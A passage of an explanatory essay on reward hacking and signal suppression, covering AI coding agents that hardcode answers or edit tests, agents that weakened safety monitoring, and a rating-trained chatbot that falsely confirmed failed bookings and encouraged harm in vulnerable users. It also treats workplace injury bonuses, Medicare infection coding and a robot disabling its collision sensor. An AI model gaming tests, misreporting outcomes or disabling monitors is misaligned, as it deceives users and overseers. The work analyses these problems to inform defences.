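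Whether more capable models cheat more depends on how cheating is measured. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, with newer Claude models as an exception. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It gave agents visible tests, ran hidden tests of the same software, and treated the gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. In an extreme case, an agent stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. But the gap also includes programs whose features work individually but fail when combined. Less capable models produce more of these without intending to cheat, which could account for some of the disagreement. Rogero (2026) reviews these and other studies in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* and calls the results mixed.

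Broken tests occur in ordinary benchmarks as well as in experiments that break them deliberately. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) used nine contest problems whose checkers reject valid solutions or contain wrong data. Eight models attempted each problem five times. In these 360 episodes, they hardcoded an answer 50 times and edited a test file 35 times, a combined rate of 23.6%. The rate was close to zero on problems with sound tests.

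In the experiment's four main conditions, agents edited test files in 95 episodes and also submitted a correct solution in 70 of them. The edits in those 70 episodes silenced a false alarm and hid no bug, so they were not strictly signal suppression. Gomez still counts them as reward hacking, with some reason. An agent that decides which alarms are false will sometimes be wrong, and the owner of the tests never learns that the tests need repair.

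An agent can also keep a test from failing by preventing it from running. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies skipping tests and altering reference outputs as the same kind of tampering as editing tests. In one of its examples, an agent acknowledged a rule against changing the tests and then added a new file to the test folder anyway.

### What changed the rates

Each row below compares the share of runs with cheating before and after one change.

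| Change | Agent and tasks | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| "Please do not cheat" | o3, one research task | 80% | 80% | METR |
| A sentence forbidding special cases | Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |
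| Option to hand the task to a human | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to hand the task to a human | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Reporting tool plus written policy | Eight models, defective tests | 23.6% | 5.3% | Gomez |

METR tested four added instructions, with 20 runs each, and under each one o3 planned to hack in 70% to 95% of runs. The rate was highest when the instruction asked o3 to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per instruction, a drop from 80% to 70% is a difference of two runs.

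One possible reason is that METR's wording was general, whereas the strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* describe the forbidden act and tell the agent what to do instead. But wording can't be the whole explanation. Ghosh also tried adding only "This session is recorded", which does neither, and Sonnet 5.5's cheats fell from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks. The model clearly matters too, since o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instructions that brought GPT-5 down to 1%.

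Restricting access to the tests has more predictable effects. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and helped most with models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, that cheated mainly by editing tests. Agents could still special-case the tests or redefine equality. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

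Letting agents report a problem instead of cheating can work very well, though not for every model. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents could submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. This helped much less with Opus 4.1 than with the OpenAI models. Gomez tested a reporting tool and a written policy against hardcoding and test editing, both separately and together. The tool alone brought the combined rate of hardcoding and test editing to 15.0%, and the policy alone brought it to 9.7%. The policy cut hardcoding from 50 episodes to 12, but test edits only from 35 to 23. With both in place, all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models.

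Gomez's agents could always mention a broken test in their submitted answer. Across the whole experiment, they raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of episodes, but in their answer in only 12%. The reporting tool may have helped partly because its instructions told the agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Testing the same tool with a neutral description would show how much the option to report contributes on its own.

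Developers could also train agents against a monitor that looks for cheating, but the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught only 42–65% of cheats on SWE-bench, compared with 86–89% on LiveCodeBench. METR warns that penalising detected cheats would favour subtler ones, and suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then changing the scoring function to close them.

### Misunderstanding, habit or pursuit of the score

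The remedy depends on why agents do this. If an agent misunderstands the task, clearer instructions should be enough. If it repeats a habit that training rewarded, developers have to change the training. An agent that pursues the score itself would obey an instruction only as far as it expected the grader to enforce it.

Misunderstanding probably explains some of the cheating. The loosest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, but they could not do both. Most of GPT-5's resulting cheating disappeared once the instructions specified which mattered more. Opus 4.1 defended one wrong solution as a way to preserve compatibility with older software.

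But agents often recognise the problem when someone asks. After o3 planned to copy the answer from the scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In Ghosh's study, the final report named the special case in all 55 cheats, though Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unprompted. These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the question may prompt a judgement the agent had not made before. Models also don't always admit fault. In cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, they called their banned shortcuts wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An October report by OpenAI, covered in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), described agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while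 carrying out tasks. One of those agents later denied having done so.

METR thinks o3 most likely learned to cheat in training, on similar tasks where cheating was rewarded, because METR's evaluations give it no reward. The timing in Ghosh's study fits this explanation. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent put the special case into its first version, before running any test. Repeated failures did not make cheating noticeably more likely. This looks more like a habit than a last resort, but an agent that reads the tests first may see the contradiction at once and decide to cheat before running them.

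The success of the human handover counts against the simplest version of both accounts. Flagging a task for a human ends the run without a pass, so an agent that cared only about passing tests would never do it. An agent with a rigid habit of cheating would keep cheating even when it could flag the task. But an agent that wanted the grader's approval might flag the task if it guessed that the grader would reward honesty.

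In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this last possibility by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that acts from fixed habit should behave the same in both cases, and one that follows its developer should break the promise more often when the leadership wants the task finished.

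A late checkpoint of o3 (a version saved near the end of a training run) showed the reverse. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. This is the best evidence that some models pursue the score. But the training run included no safety training and the test measured honesty, so the result can't show how much of the special-casing by released models has the same cause.

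Habit and pursuit of the score may also be connected. Højmark and colleagues repeated the measurement on an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, using coding style choices on which the grader and another authority disagreed. Switching the two authorities' preferences shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained in reward hacking.

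## Rewarding the absence of complaints and injury reports

When an employer pays a bonus for each month without a reported injury, the harm is the injury, the signal is the report, and the observer is usually the injured worker. Unlike a test, an injured worker can be persuaded by colleagues not to file a report. Staff can therefore earn the bonus either by working more safely or by not reporting injuries such as a sprained wrist.

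### How a group bonus works

Suppose each of the 20 people on a shift receives $100 at the end of a month in which nobody reports an injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 19 a total of $1,900. If the employer instead paid each worker for their own record, the report would still cost the injured worker $100, but the others would lose nothing. Under the group bonus, uninjured coworkers have most of the financial incentive to suppress the report.

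The pressure also changes over the month. A report on the first day may cost little, because someone else might well report an injury later anyway. On the last day the bonus is almost certain, so a report costs the full bonus. After one person has reported an injury, further reports that month cost nothing.

For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed more than 50 experts and officials about safety incentives. Several thought that bonuses for having no reported injuries could discourage reporting, especially when the reward is large and the injury is minor or easy to hide. Team rewards also create peer pressure not to report.

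Peer pressure can also make people more careful. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a group bonus for drivers in which a unit with 30 cars started the year with 6,000 Swedish kronor. Each accident deducted 100 or 200 kronor, and the group spent the rest on a party or a trip. Drivers had a reason to nag each other about speeding and also to hide accidents, although a dented car is harder to hide than an injury such as a sore back.

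### What is known about under-reporting

GAO's report opens with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. A manager who relied on injury reports there would have had a poor idea of the danger, though this doesn't show that the bonuses caused the fear, let alone the explosion.

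GAO estimated from a 2010 survey of manufacturers that 22% rewarded low injury rates. Nearly three-quarters of those gave rewards for having no reported injuries. Such schemes were more common at large sites (45%) than at small ones (12%). Some employers were under similar pressure because customers asked for their injury rates before signing a contract. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers asked had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the rest.

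There is little direct evidence that these bonuses suppress reports. GAO found only two studies of how safety incentives affect reporting, and neither found an effect. One tested rewards for safe behaviour, so it provides no evidence about rewards for low injury rates. The other asked nurses how often people reported injuries at their workplaces, and their impressions may have been wrong. Experts told GAO that the question is hard to study because researchers can't see workers' medical records. An injury that a worker hides from the employer is usually missing from the researchers' data too.

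There is much better evidence that workers often fail to report injuries, whatever the reason. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The lowest figure is for carpenter apprentices and covers reports to management of any injury in their careers. The highest is for nursing-home workers with recent low back pain and covers claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. Most of the reasons workers gave would exist without any bonus: they feared the consequences, found the process slow, didn't know how to report, or considered the injury minor or part of the job.

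The study of carpenters bears most directly on bonuses of any in the review, and it doesn't support the idea that they suppress reporting. Kyung and colleagues list incentives for avoiding injury among the factors associated with more reporting, and discipline for injured workers among those associated with less. One possible explanation is that employers who paid bonuses also did other things that encouraged reporting. Coaching workers about unsafe behaviour was also associated with more reporting, and three of the four relevant studies in GAO's review found that a good safety culture increased it. Punishing injured workers seems fairly likely to suppress reports. The average effect of bonuses is unclear, and it may depend heavily on their size and on whether a group shares them.

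### The rule against discouraging reports

In 2016, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the US, issued a rule that forbids employers to retaliate against workers for reporting injuries. Industry groups sued, arguing that the rule unlawfully banned or limited safety incentives. That November, a federal court in Texas refused to block it, according to Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track*.

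The rule left open whether withholding a bonus after a report counts as retaliation. In a memorandum to its regional offices, OSHA (2018) said it doesn't, as long as the employer has taken adequate precautions to ensure employees feel free to report. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly if workers would lose a substantial reward by reporting. OSHA suggests rewarding people who identify unsafe conditions, training all employees in their right to report, and measuring how willing they are to report.

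OSHA's 2018 memorandum replaced guidance from 2016. A critical article in the trade magazine ISHN said the earlier position prohibited rate-based schemes if they led to under-reporting. The memorandum puts more weight on the employer's precautions, and it still appears to be OSHA's position. OSHA's online index lists it as the only letter of interpretation for this provision.

The suggested precautions leave the original incentive in place and add others to counteract it. On the shift of 20, a $100 reward for pointing out the slippery floor would offset the injured worker's own loss, but not the $1,900 that the report costs everyone else. An employer could avoid the problem by paying only for hazard reports and safety suggestions, which OSHA always permits.

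### An alarm that might wake the crew

People also suppress signals when no bonus is at stake, because false alarms are a nuisance. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. At a federal hearing that July, the rig's chief electronics technician testified that its general alarm had been "inhibited". The sensors still sent information to the computer, but it would not sound the alarm automatically. He said he had asked about this and learned that the rig's managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

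Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. It kept hundreds of local alarms from triggering the general alarm over minor problems, and the bridge crew could still sound the general alarm by hand. The concern about false alarms is reasonable, since people woken by them every night may start to ignore them. But the setting also meant that a warning to the whole rig depended on somebody on the bridge acting in time.

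### Medicare's refusal to pay for hospital infections

Hospitals provide a better test because researchers can compare hospitals' bills with separate counts of infections. In October 2008, Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, stopped paying extra for eight complications it considered preventable. They included two common ones, bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins and urinary tract infections from bladder catheters.

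Medicare still pays extra if the patient already had the infection on admission, and the hospital itself records whether they did. A hospital can therefore avoid the loss by preventing infections, by recording them as present on admission, or by leaving them off the bill.

Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, studied infections that 398 hospitals or health systems had reported to a national surveillance network. Rates had been falling since long before the nonpayment rule. After it took effect, the study found no significant change in the two infections the rule covered, or in a type of pneumonia it didn't cover. The estimated rate ratios were 1.00, 1.03 and 0.99, where 1 means no change.

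*Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) reached a more favourable conclusion with data from 1,381 hospitals, about half of which reported infections. After the rule, the trends in the two infections improved by 11% and 10%, but the trends in injurious falls and severe pressure ulcers did not improve. Waters and colleagues suggest that the rule worked where hospitals already knew how to prevent the harm. This is plausible, because hospitals can't respond to a penalty by using a method that doesn't exist.

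But their infection data began only nine months before the rule, whereas Lee and colleagues had almost three years of earlier data and, for comparison, an infection the rule didn't cover. The improvement may also have had another cause. A project in Michigan had recently cut bloodstream infections in intensive care by up to 66%, and many doctors had stopped thinking of them as inevitable. If the rule reduced true infection rates at all, the effect was probably modest.

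Billing changed more clearly. Kawaie, Calderwood and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the centers for Medicare and Medicaid services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, found that billing for both infections had been rising at 569 hospitals in three states before the rule. When the rule began, the odds that a bill included the infection immediately fell by 25% for the bloodstream infection and 13% for the urinary infection. Better hygiene would probably have taken longer to affect billing, and Kawaie and colleagues note that the drop may reflect changes in coding.

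In *Centers for medicare and medicaid services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues (2018) found that hospitals marked 82% of bloodstream-infection codes and 91% of urinary-infection codes as present on admission after the rule, a large increase. Some of the increase was surely honest, because hospitals now had a reason to check new patients and record what they found. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell better records from false ones.

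Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, tried to separate miscoding from real differences in infections by comparing states. Hospitals in states that already had strict infection-reporting rules should cause fewer infections and be better at spotting those that patients arrive with. If every hospital coded accurately, hospitals in these states should bill for fewer hospital-acquired infections and more that were present on admission. The claims contradicted this pattern. Bastani and colleagues estimate that hospitals wrongly marked acquired infections as present on admission in more than 10,000 of nearly 60,000 paid claims a year, or 18.5%, costing Medicare $200 million.

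That estimate depends on adjusting properly for differences between patients. Manual checks are inconclusive. One review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found frequent miscoding, while a federal review of a few hundred records nationwide found very little. Miscoding can also be accidental, as when nurses and billing staff misunderstand each other.

The cost estimate works out at about $20,000 per miscoded claim, which is hard to reconcile with another result from Calderwood and colleagues. When hospitals acknowledged that a patient had caught an infection in their care, this affected payment in only 0.4% of bloodstream cases and 5.7% of urinary cases. If that is typical, hospitals had little to gain financially from either prevention or miscoding. But hospitals may have been most candid when it cost them nothing, and these figures would then understate what they stood to lose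 in the other cases.

In October 2014, Medicare added a stronger penalty, which reduces payments to the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on hospital-acquired conditions. Medicare's rules for fiscal 2027 continue the programme with a 1% penalty, according to the Virginia Department of Health. The programme relies less on billing codes, and *Non-Culture Diagnostics for Invasive Candidiasis* reports that five of its six measures for fiscal 2018 were infection rates from the national surveillance network. These rates measure harm more directly, but hospitals still report the infections. The same article warns that newer tests for fungal infections could raise the number of cases a hospital has to report. A hospital might then do better on the measure by not adopting the tests.

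### How higher penalties can pay for concealment

Bastani and colleagues warn that higher penalties might make miscoding worse. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, analyses a general version of this problem. In Malik's model, offenders can spend money to reduce their chance of getting caught. Because that spending is itself a cost, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. This qualifies a familiar economic argument for very high fines, which is that a government can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily, and still deter as many offences.

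Suppose a workshop owner runs a saw without a safety guard. An inspector will notice with probability 0.5 if the owner hides nothing. Spending x thousand dollars on concealment lowers the probability to 0.5/(1 + x). With a fine of F thousand dollars, the owner's expected cost is x + 0.5F/(1 + x). For fines above 2, this is lowest when x = √(0.5F) − 1. The table gives the owner's best choice for three fines, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

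| Fine | Spending on concealment | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 12.5% | 4 | 7 |
| 128 | 7 | 6.25% | 8 | 15 |

Each time the fine quadruples, the chance of detection halves, so the expected fine only doubles. Whether the higher fine helps depends on what a guard costs. If it costs 5, the owner hides the saw when the fine is 8 but buys the guard when the fine is 32. If it costs 20, the owner prefers hiding at every fine in the table. Raising the fine from 8 to 128 then makes nobody safer, and the owner spends 7 on concealment instead of 1. In the fire-alarm example each evasion had a fixed price, but here the owner spends more on concealment as the fine rises.

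Making concealment harder can work where a higher fine alone doesn't. If surprise visits make each dollar spent on concealment only a quarter as effective, the owner facing a fine of 128 would spend 12 on hiding the saw and still expect to pay 16 in fines. That total of 28 is more than the guard's price of 20, so the owner would buy the guard. Bastani and colleagues similarly recommend targeted audits and more detailed mandatory reports for hospitals. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) reports that they saw much less evidence of miscoding in states that required hospitals to identify the patient and the root cause of the infection.

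### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Chatbot users can complain by clicking a thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what language models learn when developers train them on such ratings. Their experiments reward approval as well as the absence of complaints, so the goal is only partly defined by the absence of an event. A chatbot that only had to avoid a thumbs-down could give bland answers or end conversations early, but to earn a thumbs-up it has to please the user.

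The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated behaviour less likely before the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

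The closest setting to a no-complaints goal involved a booking assistant whose tool returned an error when the user wanted to book, for example, a flight. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it acted as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the user should travel at all, for instance because of the weather. A false confirmation hides the failure, and talking the user out of the trip removes the reason to complain while leaving the tool broken.

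Williams and colleagues studied a chatbot in a therapy setting, where users described a temptation such as drug use or violence and some gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged it. This is mainly a problem of seeking approval. The researchers first made every user respond this way, then only a few, which is more realistic. Even when just 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

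Even if only 2% of users are gameable, giving them harmful encouragement can raise the average approval score. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of gameable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Average approval is then 79.2% if everyone gets good advice and 21.4% if everyone gets harmful encouragement. It is highest, at 80.2%, if only the gameable users get harmful encouragement and everyone else gets good advice. Because this is only one percentage point higher than giving everyone good advice, a developer who watches overall satisfaction might see nothing unusual.

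Standard safety tests didn't reliably catch the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), and in the 2% experiment there was no difference. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost never decided against the harmful advice and usually justified it as good for the user.

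Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples did improve the models' scores on the safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This filter often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the several versions they tested worked best everywhere.

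Filtering stopped the booking assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking. The filter was worse at recognising this, so users probably would be too. A user given a false confirmation will find out at the airport, but one who decides not to travel may never find out that the tool failed.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they involved no real people. The simulated users' ratings reflect the researchers' choices, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. In that setting, users took harmful advice and then had a good experience. The results show that training can teach a model to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, but not how many such users exist. The effect isn't limited to one model, however, since problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2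 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Other evidence involves real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This case supports the concern about approval more than the concern about hidden failures.

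Developers can reduce targeting by limiting the information a model has about the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about them.

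## A robot with a limit on collisions

A warehouse delivery robot should avoid collisions, but if its owner demands none at all, it may learn to stay parked. Engineers therefore usually set a limit on collisions. Researchers call the study of such problems safe reinforcement learning. The underlying harm is a collision, the signal is a reading from the robot's bumper, and the observer is the bumper sensor. The robot may be able to switch the sensor off, though it can't talk it out of reporting, as colleagues can with an injured worker.

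### From a forbidden event to a cost limit

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process from the fire-alarm example. Eitan Altman set out this model in a 1999 book. The robot maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit d.

Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the trip, so it can happen only once. As with the alarm, the expected cost without discounting is then the probability of a collision. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows a collision on one trip in twenty, on average.

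If the robot can collide repeatedly, the probability of a collision differs from the expected number of collisions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. A robot that hits shelves ten times on 1% of its trips, and never on the others, has a collision probability of 0.01 per trip but an expected 0.10 collisions. It would meet a limit of 0.05 on the probability but break the same limit on the expected number, so limiting the expected number is more cautious.

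Discounting can make a limit much less strict. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a collision at step 300 adds only about 0.049 to the discounted cost. A robot that was certain to crash at step 300 would therefore meet a limit of 0.05, so the limit would give it a reason to postpone collisions instead of preventing them.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how far the true probability of a collision can exceed the target when the designer spreads the allowed probability evenly over all steps and discounts the allowance along with the cost. Over 500 steps, their formula lets it reach about 1.3 times the target if γ is 0.999, and about 30 times if γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.99, the formula guarantees nothing for targets above about 3%, because the bound then exceeds 100%.

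Designers could avoid the problem by limiting the probability directly, but Mestres and colleagues found that this tended to stall learning. They suspect a single yes-or-no result gives the algorithm too little to learn from, and trained their robots on a cost for each step instead.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways to write a safety limit. These five show the main differences:

| What the designer limits | Formula | Effect on the robot |
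|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Safe trips can make up for bad ones |
| Probability of any unsafe state | P(unsafe at some step) ≤ d | Ten collisions on a trip count the same as one |
| Average cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Each step has its own limit on average cost |
| Total cost of every trip | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | No trip may go over the limit, however rare it is |
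| Cost at every step of every trip | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t | With d below 1, no collision may ever happen |

Stricter limits usually mean lower reward, but they don't make the cost signal more accurate. If the cost comes from the bumper, even the strictest limit in the table only requires that the bumper never register a collision.

### The price of a limit

Suppose careful driving returns 80 per trip with a collision probability of 0.02, and fast driving returns 100 with a probability of 0.10. Under a limit of 0.05, the robot can't always drive fast. If it always drives carefully, it leaves part of its allowance unused.

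The robot does better by choosing its speed at random before each trip. If it drives fast with probability p, the overall chance of a collision is 0.02 + 0.08p. This reaches 0.05 when p is 0.375, so the robot does best by driving fast on 37.5% of trips. Its average return is then 80 + 20 × 0.375 = 87.5.

The penalty method, also called the Lagrangian form, replaces this limit with a penalty for each collision, set by the multiplier λ. Driving fast adds 20 to the return and 0.08 to the collision probability, so the two styles tie when λ = 20/0.08 = 250. Each then scores 75 after the penalty. This λ is also the rate at which the best return increases as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the best return from 87.5 to 90, a gain of 2.5, which is 250 × 0.01.

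A fixed penalty gives the designer less control. With a penalty of 249 the robot always drives fast, and with 251 it always drives carefully. At exactly 250, every mixture of fast and careful driving scores the same, so the robot has no incentive to choose the one that meets the limit.

Designers rarely know the right penalty weight in advance. Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but only when the penalty's weight was well chosen. The right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand.

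### Switching off the bumper

Now suppose the robot can disable its bumper sensor and then drive fast. This returns 99, because disabling the sensor takes a little time. Assume the robot still collides on 10% of these trips, though the log records no collisions. The last two columns subtract a penalty of 250 times the relevant probability from the return.

| Policy | Return | Actual collisions | Recorded collisions | Score, penalty on recorded | Score, penalty on actual |
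|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 75 | 75 |
| Drive fast | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 75 | 75 |
| Disable the sensor | 99 | 0.10 | 0 | 99 | 74 |

If the penalty applies to recorded collisions, disabling the sensor is the best option for any λ above 10. As with the fire alarm, raising the penalty only increases the advantage of disabling the sensor over the other options.

The constraint doesn't prevent this either. Disabling the sensor meets the limit of 0.05 and returns 99, compared with 87.5 for the best mixture without tampering. If the robot can mix policies, it does slightly better by leaving the sensor on for half its trips and driving fast on all of them. The recorded rate is then exactly 0.05 and the return is 99.5, while the actual rate is 0.10, twice the limit. A stricter limit makes the tampering more frequent. At 0.01, the robot disables the sensor on 90%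 of its trips.

In this example, the multiplier falls from 250 to 10 once the robot can disable the sensor. To an engineer watching the training run, it would look as though the robot now had to give up only 1/25 as much reward to avoid a collision. Better driving could also lower the multiplier, so a sudden fall is a reason to inspect the sensor but doesn't prove tampering.

If the cost counts actual collisions, disabling the sensor is worse than driving fast, and the best mixture again leaves the sensor on. But the designer then needs to measure collisions without relying on the bumper, just as Osei's cost signal for the cleaning robot needed a way to detect covered dirt.

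### Where the cost comes from in a benchmark

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of the same name with eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The paper gives the exact formula for every cost. Hitting a solid obstacle adds a fixed cost at each step of contact. Inside a circular danger zone of radius r, the cost is proportional to 1 − distance/r, so it grows towards the centre. Other tasks add a cost when the robot exceeds a speed limit, rises above a height limit, leaves a permitted area or puts the wrong foot on the ground.

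The simulator calculates these costs from the true positions and speeds of everything in the scene. The robot's actions are movement commands, ranging from 2 numbers for a rolling sphere to 17 for a humanoid, so it can change its cost only by moving differently. Some robots detect obstacles with simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances. The cost doesn't depend on the lidar's readings, so collisions would still count if the lidar failed.

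This makes CRAX a good test of whether an algorithm can keep to a limit. It has no sensor to tamper with, so it provides no evidence about whether a robot would do so. The costs can still miss things an owner might care about. In one task, the robot pushes a block to a goal and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard itself, but not when the block passes through one.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500 million steps and called a policy safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. Where each bad step costs 1, a safe policy can still average almost 25 bad steps per episode. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores costs, was safe in 12% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. A version with a fixed penalty was safe in 50%, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier during training, was safe in 96%. But PPO-Lagrangian had the highest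 reward of any safe method in only 2 combinations. P3O, which raises its penalty when the robot breaks the limit, had the highest in 8, though it was safe in only 71%.

Training in simulation also offers some protection for real robots. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the physical machines without further training, so the robots couldn't learn by trial and error that disabling a real sensor would increase their reward. This protection ends if the owner lets the robot keep learning from its own sensors. It also depends on how closely the simulation matches the real world, and the experiments didn't meet all the assumptions behind the paper's mathematical guarantees.

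### Room to spare and a limit of zero

A constraint can stop the robot from taking ever more precautions, though it doesn't prevent cheating. If the limit in the warehouse is raised to 0.15, fast driving meets it with 0.05 to spare, and the multiplier is zero. The robot then has no reason to give up even 1 unit of reward to halve its collision risk. Under a penalty of 250, halving the risk would be worth 12.5.

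Plain PPO stayed within the cost limit on two of the easiest tasks in CRAX, so the limit did not rule out any of the behavior PPO learned. One task requires a humanoid to move under a low ceiling, and the other requires a two-legged robot to step around hazards.

When the limit does matter, each further tightening tends to lower the reward by more than the last. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it. One would expect this from an agent that first gives up the risks that add least to its reward.

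Trained agents don't always use all the cost the limit allows. In the same benchmark, an algorithm called SACLag ended with a cost of 5.4 on one navigation task and 0.4 on a speed-limit task, far below the limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and earned more reward. The objective gives no reward for staying further below the limit, so SACLag's low costs probably reflect imperfect learning rather than an incentive.

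Any risk of collision breaks a limit of zero, and even careful driving carries some risk. If parking were perfectly safe, the robot would have to stay parked. But someone could still drive into a parked robot, so no policy meets the limit. The usual algorithm would then keep raising λ. Any measure that reduces the risk, however slightly, becomes worthwhile at some value of λ, so a simple safety rule can lead the robot to keep adding protective measures indefinitely.

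### Blocking the action

Designers can also use a shield, a program that checks each action the agent chooses and replaces unsafe ones before they happen. Mestres and colleagues note that shields can guarantee a system's safety but don't by themselves find the best policy within a limit.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a shield by copying a person's decisions. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched an agent learn an Atari video game and blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe". A catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, or shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A neural network trained to imitate these decisions, the Blocker, then took over for the rest of the run. The agents had no catastrophes in either game. In Pong, the Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously been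 rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

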